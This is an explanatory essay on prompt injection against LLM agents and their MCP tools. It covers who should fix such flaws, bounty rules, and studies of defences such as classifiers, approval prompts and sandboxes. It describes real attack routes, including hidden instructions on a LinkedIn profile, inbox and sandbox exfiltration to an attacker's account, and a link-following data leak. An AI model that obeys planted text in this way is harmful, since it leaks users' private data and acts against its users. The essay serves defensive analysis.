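# Fixing prompt-injection vulnerabilities in the tools of LLM agents, and who is responsible for the fix

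## How an injected instruction reaches a tool, and who built each part

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM). An attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model acts on them as if they came from its legitimate users. If the software can also send email, query a database or run code, a sentence on a web page can trigger those actions. This raises the question of who should fix the flaw, because the model that followed the instruction, the tool that carried it out and the product that connected the two often come from different companies.

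The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), after Riley Goodside had shown that text submitted for translation could override the request to translate it. Goodside's example is a direct prompt injection, because the attacker is the person typing. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), where the attacker leaves instructions in material that the system will later retrieve, without interacting with the system directly. They demonstrated it on their own applications and on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

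Direct prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, where a user tricks a model into producing something its maker forbids. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), treats jailbreaking as a separate issue because developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor rather than a problem of their own.

### Agents, tools and MCP

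Willison's *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) gives this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates the loop with travel expenses. Asked to file a traveller's receipts, the agent transcribes each photo, categorises the expense and submits it through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask permission to look up the expense policy, read it and try again. These steps aren't scripted in advance. Each one depends on what the model has just read, so an attacker who can insert text into that material may be able to influence what the agent does next.

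NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The platform is the model and the surrounding agent software that a vendor such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI supplies.

A tool is a function or connector that the agent can call, such as a database query, a web fetch or a mail sender. The model outputs a request that names the tool and fills in the inputs, and ordinary software then runs the tool. Many agents now make these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and has since donated to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in July 2026 that its main development kits were downloaded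 close to half a billion times a month, which reflects developers' activity more than the number of people using agents.

*Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, describes how a model calls a tool. An MCP client inside the application requests a list of tools from an MCP server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema of its inputs. The model picks a tool, the client sends the call, the server executes it, and the client returns the result to the model. In the specification's example, the input is a city and the result is a line of text about its weather.

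In the Model Context Protocol's documented architecture, the full conversation stays with the host, the application that runs the clients. A server receives only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects privacy, but it also matters for assigning blame, because a mail server that receives a well-formed request to send a message cannot ordinarily tell whether the request came from the user's instructions or from text on a web page.

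### Four steps from a profile to an email

An injection path is the route from attacker-written text, through the model, to a harmful action. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, provided a harmless example in 2025. He suspected that AI tools were writing the recruiting messages he received through LinkedIn, so he added a line to his profile asking any language model that read it to include a recipe for flan. The Daily Dot's *Can't believe this actually works* (2025) reports that a recruiter soon sent him an email containing the recipe. The route had four steps.

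1. Outside text enters. The recruiter's software fetched Mattis's profile, as it had to if it was going to write him a personal message. Mattis needed no account on that software.
2. The model reads the text alongside its orders. The profile and the recruiter's instruction to draft a message reached the model together.
3. The model calls a tool. It took the line in the profile for an instruction, wrote the recipe into the draft and passed the draft to whatever function sends mail.
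4. The call has an effect. The email went out under the recruiter's name.

Mattis could observe only the first and last steps, so the middle two are reconstructed from how such products usually work. A person may have pressed "send". The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. If someone had that chance here, they did not stop the dessert recipe from being sent.

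The payload is the particular text used in an attack, in this case the wording of Mattis's line. Another LinkedIn user later put a different payload through what looks like the same path. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* reports that he received recruiters' messages in mock Old English that addressed him as "My Lord". A filter that looked for recipes would not have caught this second payload.

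The flan email was harmless only because of the limits on what the recruiter's software could reach and do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a harmful case. An email from a stranger carries hidden instructions, and the agent that manages the recipient's inbox collects sensitive messages and forwards them to the attacker. The mailbox both lets the attacker's text in and carries the stolen messages out. A tool's output goes straight into the text the model works from, so an injection can enter even through a tool that only reads.

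### Who supplies each part

Four parties stand behind a path like this one. The recruiting case shows what each contributes.

| Party | What it supplies | In the recruiting case |
|---|---|---|
| Platform vendor | The model and the agent software around it | The model that took a line of profile text for an order |
| Tool maker | A function or connector, often as an MCP server | The profile reader and the mail sender |
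| Application builder | The product or workflow that joins platform, tools, data and credentials | The recruiting product that fed profiles to the model and let its drafts go out as email |
| Deployer | The configuration and day-to-day running | The recruiter or firm that connected its accounts and chose what needed approval |

One company may fill several of these roles. Anthropic is both platform vendor and application builder for Claude Code, its coding agent. Someone who adds MCP servers to a desktop assistant becomes both an application builder and a deployer, quite possibly without writing any code or thinking of themselves as either. In Anthropic's desktop product, that person also chooses for each action whether the agent may always take it, must ask first, or may not take it.

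Other accounts divide the system differently. Anthropic counts four components: the model, the harness (its instructions and guardrails), the tools, and the environment, which covers where the agent runs and what it can reach. The Frontier Model Forum groups harness providers with tool providers, and adds users and the outside services that agents deal with, such as merchants' websites. Both conclude that security depends on everyone in the chain, which is accurate as a description of who controls what. A well-trained model can still do damage through an overly permissive tool, and a careful deployer cannot retrain the model. But both documents present the platform vendors' perspective, and "shared responsibility" leaves open who has to act on a particular vulnerability report.

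### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older flaw with a well-understood fix, and people from web security often expect prompt injection to have a similar one. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. SQL injection is possible when a program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command. A visitor can then type a fragment of SQL into a username field and make the database delete its table of users.

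The fix is to use a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the username, and sends the username separately as a value. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a name to look up, never as part of the command.

In 2022 Willison hoped that language models would have separate fields for instructions and data. OpenAI already had a model with two such fields, but it still followed instructions placed in the data field. By April 2023 Willison had added a note calling the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

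*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains how the two attacks differ. A database engine handles commands and values by different mechanisms, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them. A language model has only one mechanism, which predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far. An application may keep its instructions and a candidate's CV in separate files, but it joins them into a single sequence before passing them to the model, which has no separate channel for receiving the CV only as data.

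David C therefore prefers to compare prompt injection to the confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of waiting for a complete fix. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. Nothing inside the model is equivalent to the placeholder, but the separation can still exist in conventional code around it, as in the research design CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and checks actions against fixed rules.

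### How models tell speakers apart

Vendors try to separate the different kinds of text within the single sequence. They wrap each piece in markers that give its role (system instructions, user, tool output, the model's own reasoning) and train the model to give the roles different authority. The model is supposed to treat tool output as information and never as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these markers and found that they rely largely on how the text sounds.

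The first tests were in chat, on six OpenAI models. Harmful requests from a standard set of 313 succeeded at most 4% of the time. The researchers then added text to the user's message that imitated the model's private reasoning and offered a justification for complying, and average success rose to about 60%. Absurd justifications did nearly as well as plausible ones. But when a second model reworded the fake reasoning, keeping the argument but removing phrases typical of the target model, average success fell from 61% to 10%.

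That drop concerns fake reasoning in a chat window, and it does not measure how much safer an agent would be if someone reworded its web pages before it read them. Ye and colleagues point out that users have no uniform style to strip out, so for agents they instead varied the text around a fixed command to upload a private file. They hid each version in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Over 1,000 attempts, they measured how strongly the model's internal activity marked the command as coming from the user. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where that signal was weakest and 70% where it was strongest.

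The measurement uses simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input. The researchers trained them on identical passages wrapped in different role markers, so the classifiers could learn only from the markers. The researchers then relabelled real user messages as tool output. In four open models, the classifiers still rated the text as 76 to 88% "user" on average, and never as more than 20% "tool".

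This qualifies the NCSC account a little. Models do represent who is speaking, and they do it rather well when the conversation is correctly labelled. But wording affects the same internal signal as the label, and the attacker chooses the wording. It is an open question whether better training could separate the two. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial systems may behave differently.

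In a separate agent test, plain injections without the fake reasoning succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where they succeeded 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute the low rates to models having memorised familiar attacks. This is an inference from how readily attacks succeed again once the text changes, but it fits the rest of their data. A model that doesn't follow the payload in a vulnerability report may therefore still follow differently worded instructions in tool output.

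### When an injection can steal data

An injected instruction does damage only if the agent has the means. For the theft of data, Willison reduced the means to three conditions, which he calls the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written;
- a way to communicate with the outside, through which the data can leave.

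Sending private data to an attacker is called exfiltration, and it can happen through features that don't appear to send data. An agent that can load an image from a web address can put stolen text in the address, and so can an agent that shows the user a link to click. The inbox agent in the Frontier Model Forum's example meets all three conditions with a single tool. That theft fails if any one condition is removed, so that the agent reads mail only from trusted senders, cannot see the sensitive messages, or can write only to approved recipients.

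The trifecta is a test for data theft and should not be used as a general test of safety. An agent can follow an injected instruction to delete files or change a record without being able to send data out, and the recruiter's email needed no private data.

An agent is dangerous when it can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send data out. This matters for assigning responsibility mainly because each part of such an agent can be working as designed. Sometimes a single product meets all three conditions. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and open pull requests that might leak their contents. Willison lists seventeen products and features in which researchers reported this kind of data theft between April 2023 and June 2025, among them ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost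 all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But MCP encourages people to combine tools from different makers. One server may supply the private data, a second the stranger's text and a third the outgoing connection, and then only whoever combined them was ever in a position to see the whole path.

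## Judging whether a report describes a vulnerability

A prompt-injection report usually includes a demonstration in which a researcher puts text where an agent will read it, and the agent does something its user did not ask for. This shows that the model followed the text, a known failing of language models. The person judging the report still has to find out what allowed that mistake to cause harm, because that is usually the part somebody can fix.

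Joseph Thacker's *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (November 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from a vulnerability, using the example of an assistant that lets people chat with their email. A stranger sends a message containing hidden instructions to pass on a summary of the mailbox. The assistant could leak the summary by displaying an image whose web address contains it, by emailing it out, or by requesting a web page whose address contains it. The model makes the same mistake each time, but each route has a different fix. The application can stop loading images from unknown sites, ask the user before sending mail, or fetch only addresses that the user supplied. Fixing only the image display would leave the other two routes open.

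### Five questions about the demonstration

The first question is who could have written the injected text. If only the user could, attacker and victim are the same person, and the report probably describes a jailbreak. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on anyone but the attacker. If the agent reads email, shared documents, web pages or log files, a stranger could have written the text, so the attacker may be someone other than the user.

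The next question is what data the agent can read and what actions it can take with the user's credentials. A considerate researcher demonstrates a flaw on something harmless, such as a test file, so the reviewer has to consider what else the agent could have read or done.

The third question is what the agent did without approval. An approval step counts in a product's favour, but less than one might expect. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes a test, published by Anthropic in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers each had a coding session where one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, so a reviewer should hesitate to dismiss a report just because the victim would have had to click "allow".

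The next thing to consider is the security boundary, a limit that the product should enforce on who may read or do what. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bounty platform Intigriti, gives the example of an injection that makes a customer-service chatbot look up another customer's order. Intigriti considers this a normal case for CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. Harmful or biased model output does not fit the scale.

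Vendors also decide what counts as a vulnerability in some cases. Claude Code has a mode that accepts file edits automatically, and other software on the machine may execute the edited files. Anthropic does not count such execution as a vulnerability and holds the user who turned on the mode responsible.

The last consideration is how often the attack reproduces, since a model can respond differently to the same input from one run to the next. OpenAI (2026) requires a success rate of at least 50% in the bounty program it opened in March 2026 for AI abuse and safety risks. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, looked for consistent results in at least seven of ten runs, but for a different purpose. They were trying to extract applications' system prompts, which are the developers' hidden instructions.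 Where they could not ask the developer, repetition helped them tell a real leak from text the model had made up.

A threshold like OpenAI's is a reasonable rule for paying bounties but a poor measure of danger, because an attacker can try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a success rate of 10%, an attacker who sends twenty emails has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one wording tends to refuse it again, but an attacker can vary the wording.

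### Is the injection itself the flaw?

Thacker argues that injection is usually a delivery mechanism. He estimates that around 95% of the time, the actual vulnerability is what the application lets the model do afterwards. Some classifications treat injection as a flaw in its own right. The bounty program 0DIN has a prompt injection class, with severity from low to high. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems also has a prompt injection entry, although Microsoft rates the severity by the consequences.

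Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. In security, a weakness is a general kind of defect, while a vulnerability is an instance in a particular product that an attacker can exploit. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly define a vulnerability as a loophole that requires a fix and distinguish it from an "abuse risk", which is often inherent in a feature that the company should keep but protect. A model's tendency to follow instructions in strangers' text resembles a weakness or an abuse risk, but an assistant has a loophole if it loads any image the model requests.

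A July 2026 case in Willison's log is useful for comparing the two views. Claude's web-fetching tool could open an address only if the user had typed it, the search tool had returned it, or a page the tool had already fetched linked to it. This stopped Claude from writing private data into an address it composed itself. Ayush Paul got around the restriction by building a site where the sequence of links that Claude followed revealed private data to the site's owner, and obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, paid no bounty, and stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

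If the injection is the flaw, the defect was that Claude believed a false explanation on a web page, and the remedy would be more training, with no clear end point. On Thacker's view, the defect was the exception for links on fetched pages, which Anthropic could remove regardless of what the next page claimed. His account identifies what Anthropic changed, but it leaves out that even after this fix, Claude might still believe another false page and misuse a different tool.

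Thacker accepts that there are exceptions, where injection is the vulnerability and developers can only reduce it. His example is an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can get text into the logs may cause it to ignore a real intrusion. Developers have no outgoing message or tool call to restrict, because the harm is the wrong judgement itself. A person could review every alert, but that would defeat the purpose of having the analyst.

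Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot for Word, which Willison also records, seems closer to this exception than to the rule. Hidden instructions in a source document make Copilot alter the user's draft and copy the instructions into it, so the draft can infect other documents. Microsoft could not stop Copilot from drafting from source documents without removing the feature itself. It had 144 days to work on the problem before publication, and by late July 2026 no mitigation covered the whole class of attack. Thacker's 5% may grow as companies give agents more decisions to make.

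For most reports, Thacker's approach is still the better starting point, partly because of how bounty programs treat duplicates. They generally pay only the first person to report a flaw, and Anthropic pays once for several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause. If the cause is always "prompt injection", a report about images and a report about outgoing mail count as duplicates, and a reviewer may close the second while attackers can still use the route it describes. Thacker has a financial interest, since he says such mergers have cost him money, but they also harm the product's users. He advises researchers to name the unsafe action in the title, as in "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

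Requiring proof of prompt injection can also lead a reviewer to reject a working attack. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Claude unpacked an archive from a website and then ran code that unexpectedly loaded one of the archive's files. Rehberger reported a success rate of 80%. Willison first labelled this prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that Claude had never followed an instruction from the site.

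### How often the model is a necessary step

Thacker's 95% figure is based on experience. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, counted a related quantity while building a dataset for testing automated repairs. They searched three public vulnerability databases for records matching the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software. After they removed duplicates, 2,888 records remained.

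Five security researchers then reviewed the records by hand, including the demonstrations, discussions and patches. They determined whether the flaw concerned an LLM system and where the attacker's input entered. They traced that input through model outputs, tool calls and application code to the vulnerable operation, and checked whether the exploit depended on the model's behaviour. Each researcher labelled every vulnerability independently before the group resolved disagreements. They excluded cases with too little evidence from the final set.

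The review discarded 2,772 records and kept 116. In 75 of these, an attacker could exploit a flaw in LLM software without the model doing anything, for example by sending an ordinary request that wrote files where it should not. The other 41 could be exploited only through the model. These LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, as the researchers call them, fall into five categories.

| What goes wrong | Count | Example |
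|---|---|---|
| The application executes code or an expression that the model wrote | 20 | The maths component of LangChain, a library for building LLM applications |
| The application runs a database query that the model wrote | 7 | LlamaIndex, where a generated query could create files |
| The model chooses a tool, or fills in its inputs, for a privileged action | 7 | An MCP server that converts files to Markdown |
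| The application displays the model's output unsafely | 4 | ChuanhuChatGPT, which displayed generated HTML without cleaning it |
| The application parses or dispatches the model's output unsafely | 3 | The tool-call parser in vLLM, software for running models |

Each category has an unsafe step after the model, in code that a developer can change. This agrees with Thacker, but the result follows partly from the method. Vulnerability databases record flaws in software products, and a case in which a false log entry misled an AI analyst is less likely to be recorded, so the dataset cannot test his estimate.

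Of the 41 vulnerabilities, 21 (51.2%) are rated critical. This is probably largely because nearly half involve running code that the model wrote, and an attacker who can run code can often take over the machine. The critical share is higher than for other flaws, but it is less clear by how much. In the abstract, it is 15.5% higher than for other vulnerabilities in LLM software and 30.3% higher than for conventional ones, while in the analysis the figures are 28.8% and 35.1%.

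The components are all open source and come mainly from one platform's list, so hosted products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot are missing. The seven cases of unsafe tool use among 41 therefore don't show how common such flaws are in the agents that most people use. The more useful result for a reviewer is that, even in AI software, most vulnerability records have nothing to do with the model and describe ordinary bugs that need the usual fixes.

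### What the vendors accept

Bounty rules determine which reports a company pays for and strongly influence which ones its staff take seriously. The table compares Microsoft's severity classification and Copilot program, OpenAI's safety bounty and Anthropic's policy of May 2026. The details of Google's AI program, which opened in October 2025, come from SecurityWeek and from Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

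| Vendor | Injection that qualifies | Excluded or sent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | It exposes another user's data or takes privileged actions in their name: Critical if the victim need not click, Important if they must | Effects on the attacker alone; leaked system prompts; content problems |
| Google | It changes a victim's account or data (base reward up to $20,000) or exfiltrates sensitive data (up to $15,000) | Content problems, which users report inside the product |
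| OpenAI | A third party's text hijacks a victim's agent into a harmful action or a leak, at least half the time | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses with no demonstrated harm |
| Anthropic | No separate entry; the program covers vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Model content and responses, including jailbreaks |

OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes Google's examples of qualifying attacks: an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that sends the attacker a summary of someone's email. Google had previously handled AI reports under its abuse program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

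OpenAI's safety program accepts issues that pose a real risk of abuse even if they are not security vulnerabilities, and staff can move reports between the safety and security programs. Staff can therefore accept a report without first deciding whether it describes a security vulnerability. This is a change from an earlier OpenAI policy, quoted by Yang and colleagues, which said that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

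At Microsoft, the classification also affects the bounty. The Copilot program pays up to $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that contains prompt injection, and up to $30,000 for code injection. A report that qualifies for both earns the higher award, so a researcher who finds that a prompt injection can trigger unsafe code execution has good reason to say so in the title.

Companies disagree about whether extracting a system prompt exposes a vulnerability. Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms and extracted system prompts from more than 80% of them. Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem a medium-severity vulnerability, and the other four platforms assigned no severity. Microsoft states that extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability. The five questions help here because the user usually extracts the developer's instructions, and nobody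 else's data is involved. But 1.6% of the leaking applications also exposed secrets such as access keys. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the key to a mapping service in the prompt. A reviewer can report an exposed key as a definite flaw to the developer, who should move it out of the prompt.

A vendor may refuse to pay for a report that describes a real flaw. Microsoft may decline reports in categories for which it is already investigating broad mitigations. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that it would probably close reports of bypassed permission prompts in Claude Code as duplicates while it worked on a more general fix. For a hacking event in early 2026, Microsoft excluded vulnerabilities in insecurely designed agents that users had built, and those it could address by changing only the documentation. These rules are sensible ways to limit a budget, but the attack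 described in a rejected report may still work.

### A report that Anthropic's program closed within an hour

In October 2025 Rehberger found a way to steal data through Claude's code interpreter, a sandbox where the model runs programs, and described it in *Claude Pirate* on his blog, Embrace The Red. Anthropic had given the sandbox network access, which the default setting, "Package managers only", limited to a short list of approved addresses. Because the list included Anthropic's own API, instructions in a malicious document could make Claude save private data, such as the user's last conversation, to a file and upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account.

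Rehberger reported this through the bounty platform HackerOne on 25 October. Anthropic's program closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. Rehberger objected: "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." By 30 October, Anthropic had confirmed that data exfiltration flaws of this kind were in scope and that closing the report had been a mistake in its process.

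The answers to the five questions would have supported the opposite conclusion from the start. A stranger could write the document, and Claude could read the user's past conversations. The documented safeguard was for the user to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. The file ended up in another customer's account, which clearly breached a boundary. Only the question about reproduction gave some reason to hesitate, because the attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt and then failed for a long time before he found a more reliable version.

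Rehberger suggested restricting the sandbox so that Claude could communicate only with the logged-in user's account. That would be a path fix, which removes or restricts a step in the attack's route so that the attack's wording no longer matters. That such a fix was available is good evidence that the report concerned more than the model's behaviour. The reviewer seems to have classified the report by what happened to the model and overlooked the missing account check. Anthropic's May 2026 policy still makes that error easy, because it excludes issues with "model content and responses" and does not mention prompt injection or exfiltration by name.

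The route reappeared in January 2026 in Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work that Anthropic had released as a research preview. Two days after the release, the security company PromptArmor published a demonstration, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, in which a user connects a folder of property documents and uploads a file with hidden instructions. Cowork then sends a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account, without ever asking for approval. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw Rehberger had found but had not fixed it.

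The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a different scenario, PromptArmor also tested Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting injection, and the model sent out customer records by the same route. A stronger model might have made the attack harder, but the upload path remained open.

Anthropic had advised users to keep sensitive local files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that the company was also encouraging people to organise their desktops with Cowork, and that the product was for people without technical training. Under the May 2026 bounty rules, reports about a research preview count as "non-core" for the first month. This report would have counted as non-core too, even though the flaw was older than the product.

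On 16 January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access. This was eleven weeks after Anthropic accepted that Rehberger's report was in scope.

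## What the model and platform vendor can close

Anthropic could have addressed the theft of files from Cowork in two ways. Training Claude to follow hidden instructions less often would make each attempt less likely to succeed, while fixing the path would make it impossible to upload files to other customers' accounts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, similarly distinguishes training, system prompts and classifiers, which influence how an agent tends to behave, from the environment it runs in, which limits the actions it can take.

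The table sorts a platform vendor's main defences on that basis.

| Defence | Lowers the odds or removes a possibility |
|---|---|
| Training the model to ignore embedded instructions | Lowers the odds |
| A classifier on incoming text | Lowers the odds |
| Approval prompts | Lower the odds, by an amount that depends on the user's attention |
| A classifier on proposed actions | Lowers the odds |
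| Sandboxes and network limits | Remove whatever lies outside the limits, and leave open everything inside them |
| Planning without sight of untrusted text, as in CaMeL | Removes injected steps, but false information can still reach the planned ones |

### Training the model

When a vendor trains a model on examples of injected instructions, every application built on the model benefits without changing anything. But it is hard to find out how well the training has worked.

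*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed why a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. The paper tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences rely on how the prompt presents trusted and untrusted text. The ready-made injections in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but attacks that searched for wording suited to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

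Those were research methods from 2025 or earlier, so the 90% figure doesn't describe current commercial models. In several tests since then, people have attacked such models directly and revised their attempts as they went. The security company Gray Swan ran the largest test with published results, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies sponsored the test, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper.

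Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment, and tried to trigger a particular harmful action. In most cases, an attempt succeeded only if the agent's final reply also showed no sign of what had happened. The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes kept growing roughly in proportion to attempts.

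The participants could read the conversation so far and knew which tool call to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt to the agent's replies over several turns, and they ran most of the models with extended reasoning switched off. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it is also running a bug bounty against production agents, which include the software around the model.

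Repeated attempts also make attacks on newer models more likely to succeed. On another Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time, rising to between 5% and 6% when the attacker can adapt over 100 attempts.

A smaller public test produced no successful attacks. In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval gave an agent called Fiu an email address and a file of secrets, then invited readers of the forum Hacker News to extract the secrets by email for a bounty sponsored by the company Corgea. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about fifteen lines of security instructions, including the file's name and an order never to reveal its contents. By June, Willison reported, about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts without success, and model usage had cost $500.

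Irarrázaval (2026) notes in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* that he tested only one model, the most capable that Anthropic then offered, and that most attackers sent one-off emails. He thinks a patient attacker with twenty exchanges would be more dangerous. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began skipping messages as probable injections, and at around email 500 it noted in its memory that this looked like a coordinated security exercise. An inbox assistant in ordinary use gets no such warning, and it has to act on some of the mail it reads. Willison found the result surprising but still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

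These results also come from some of the best-defended models available. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested a standard AgentDojo attack on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run locally. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 16.7% of the time. Within the two model families compared by size, the larger models followed injections more often, so greater capability does not by itself make a model more resistant. An application builder who replaces a vendor's flagship model with a small local one may lose most of the protection that training provided.

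### Classifiers on incoming text

A platform can also scan material before the model reads it. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic uses a classifier to check web pages, files and tool outputs for attempts to take control of the agent. If something looks suspicious, the system adds a warning and passes the material to Claude. The defence therefore works only if the classifier detects the attack and Claude follows the warning.

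Anthropic argues for scanning the output of trusted tools as carefully as web pages. A GitHub connector can pass every malware check and still deliver a project description written by a stranger. Reviewing the logs afterwards helps little, because they show only a successful, authorised call.

These classifiers look for text that conflicts with what the user wants, so they have little to detect when the user submits the attacker's text. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded a colleague by email to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine set-up steps with an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented this, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

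### Approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked the user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. A refusal stops the action, but Anthropic's usage data from May 2026 showed that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts. By August the company reported 97%.

Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at a single command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks.

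The study of 1,053 testers, 13.6% of whom refused a clearly dangerous command, measures attention more directly. Anthropic paid for it and recruited the testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937 (89%). It blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved and allowed only six that the tester had refused.

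The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or accounts at risk, which may have made them less careful than at work. The study also used plainly dangerous commands. An injected action that resembles the user's task would be harder for both people and the classifier to catch, and the study does not show how much harder. Still, a gap this large is hard to attribute to the artificial setting, and it is strong evidence against any fix that only adds another approval prompt.

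### Classifiers on proposed actions

Auto mode sends each tool call to a classifier, which checks whether the action is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When the classifier blocks a call, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

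Before the change, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for prompt injection. The test used the versions available on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft or fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running with Codex's own automatic reviewer, 5.83% succeeded.

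The result is better evidence about the Claude models than about auto mode. With permission checks switched off and no additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160, so auto mode's classifier had almost no successful attacks to block. The Codex results show more clearly what an action reviewer can add. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on.

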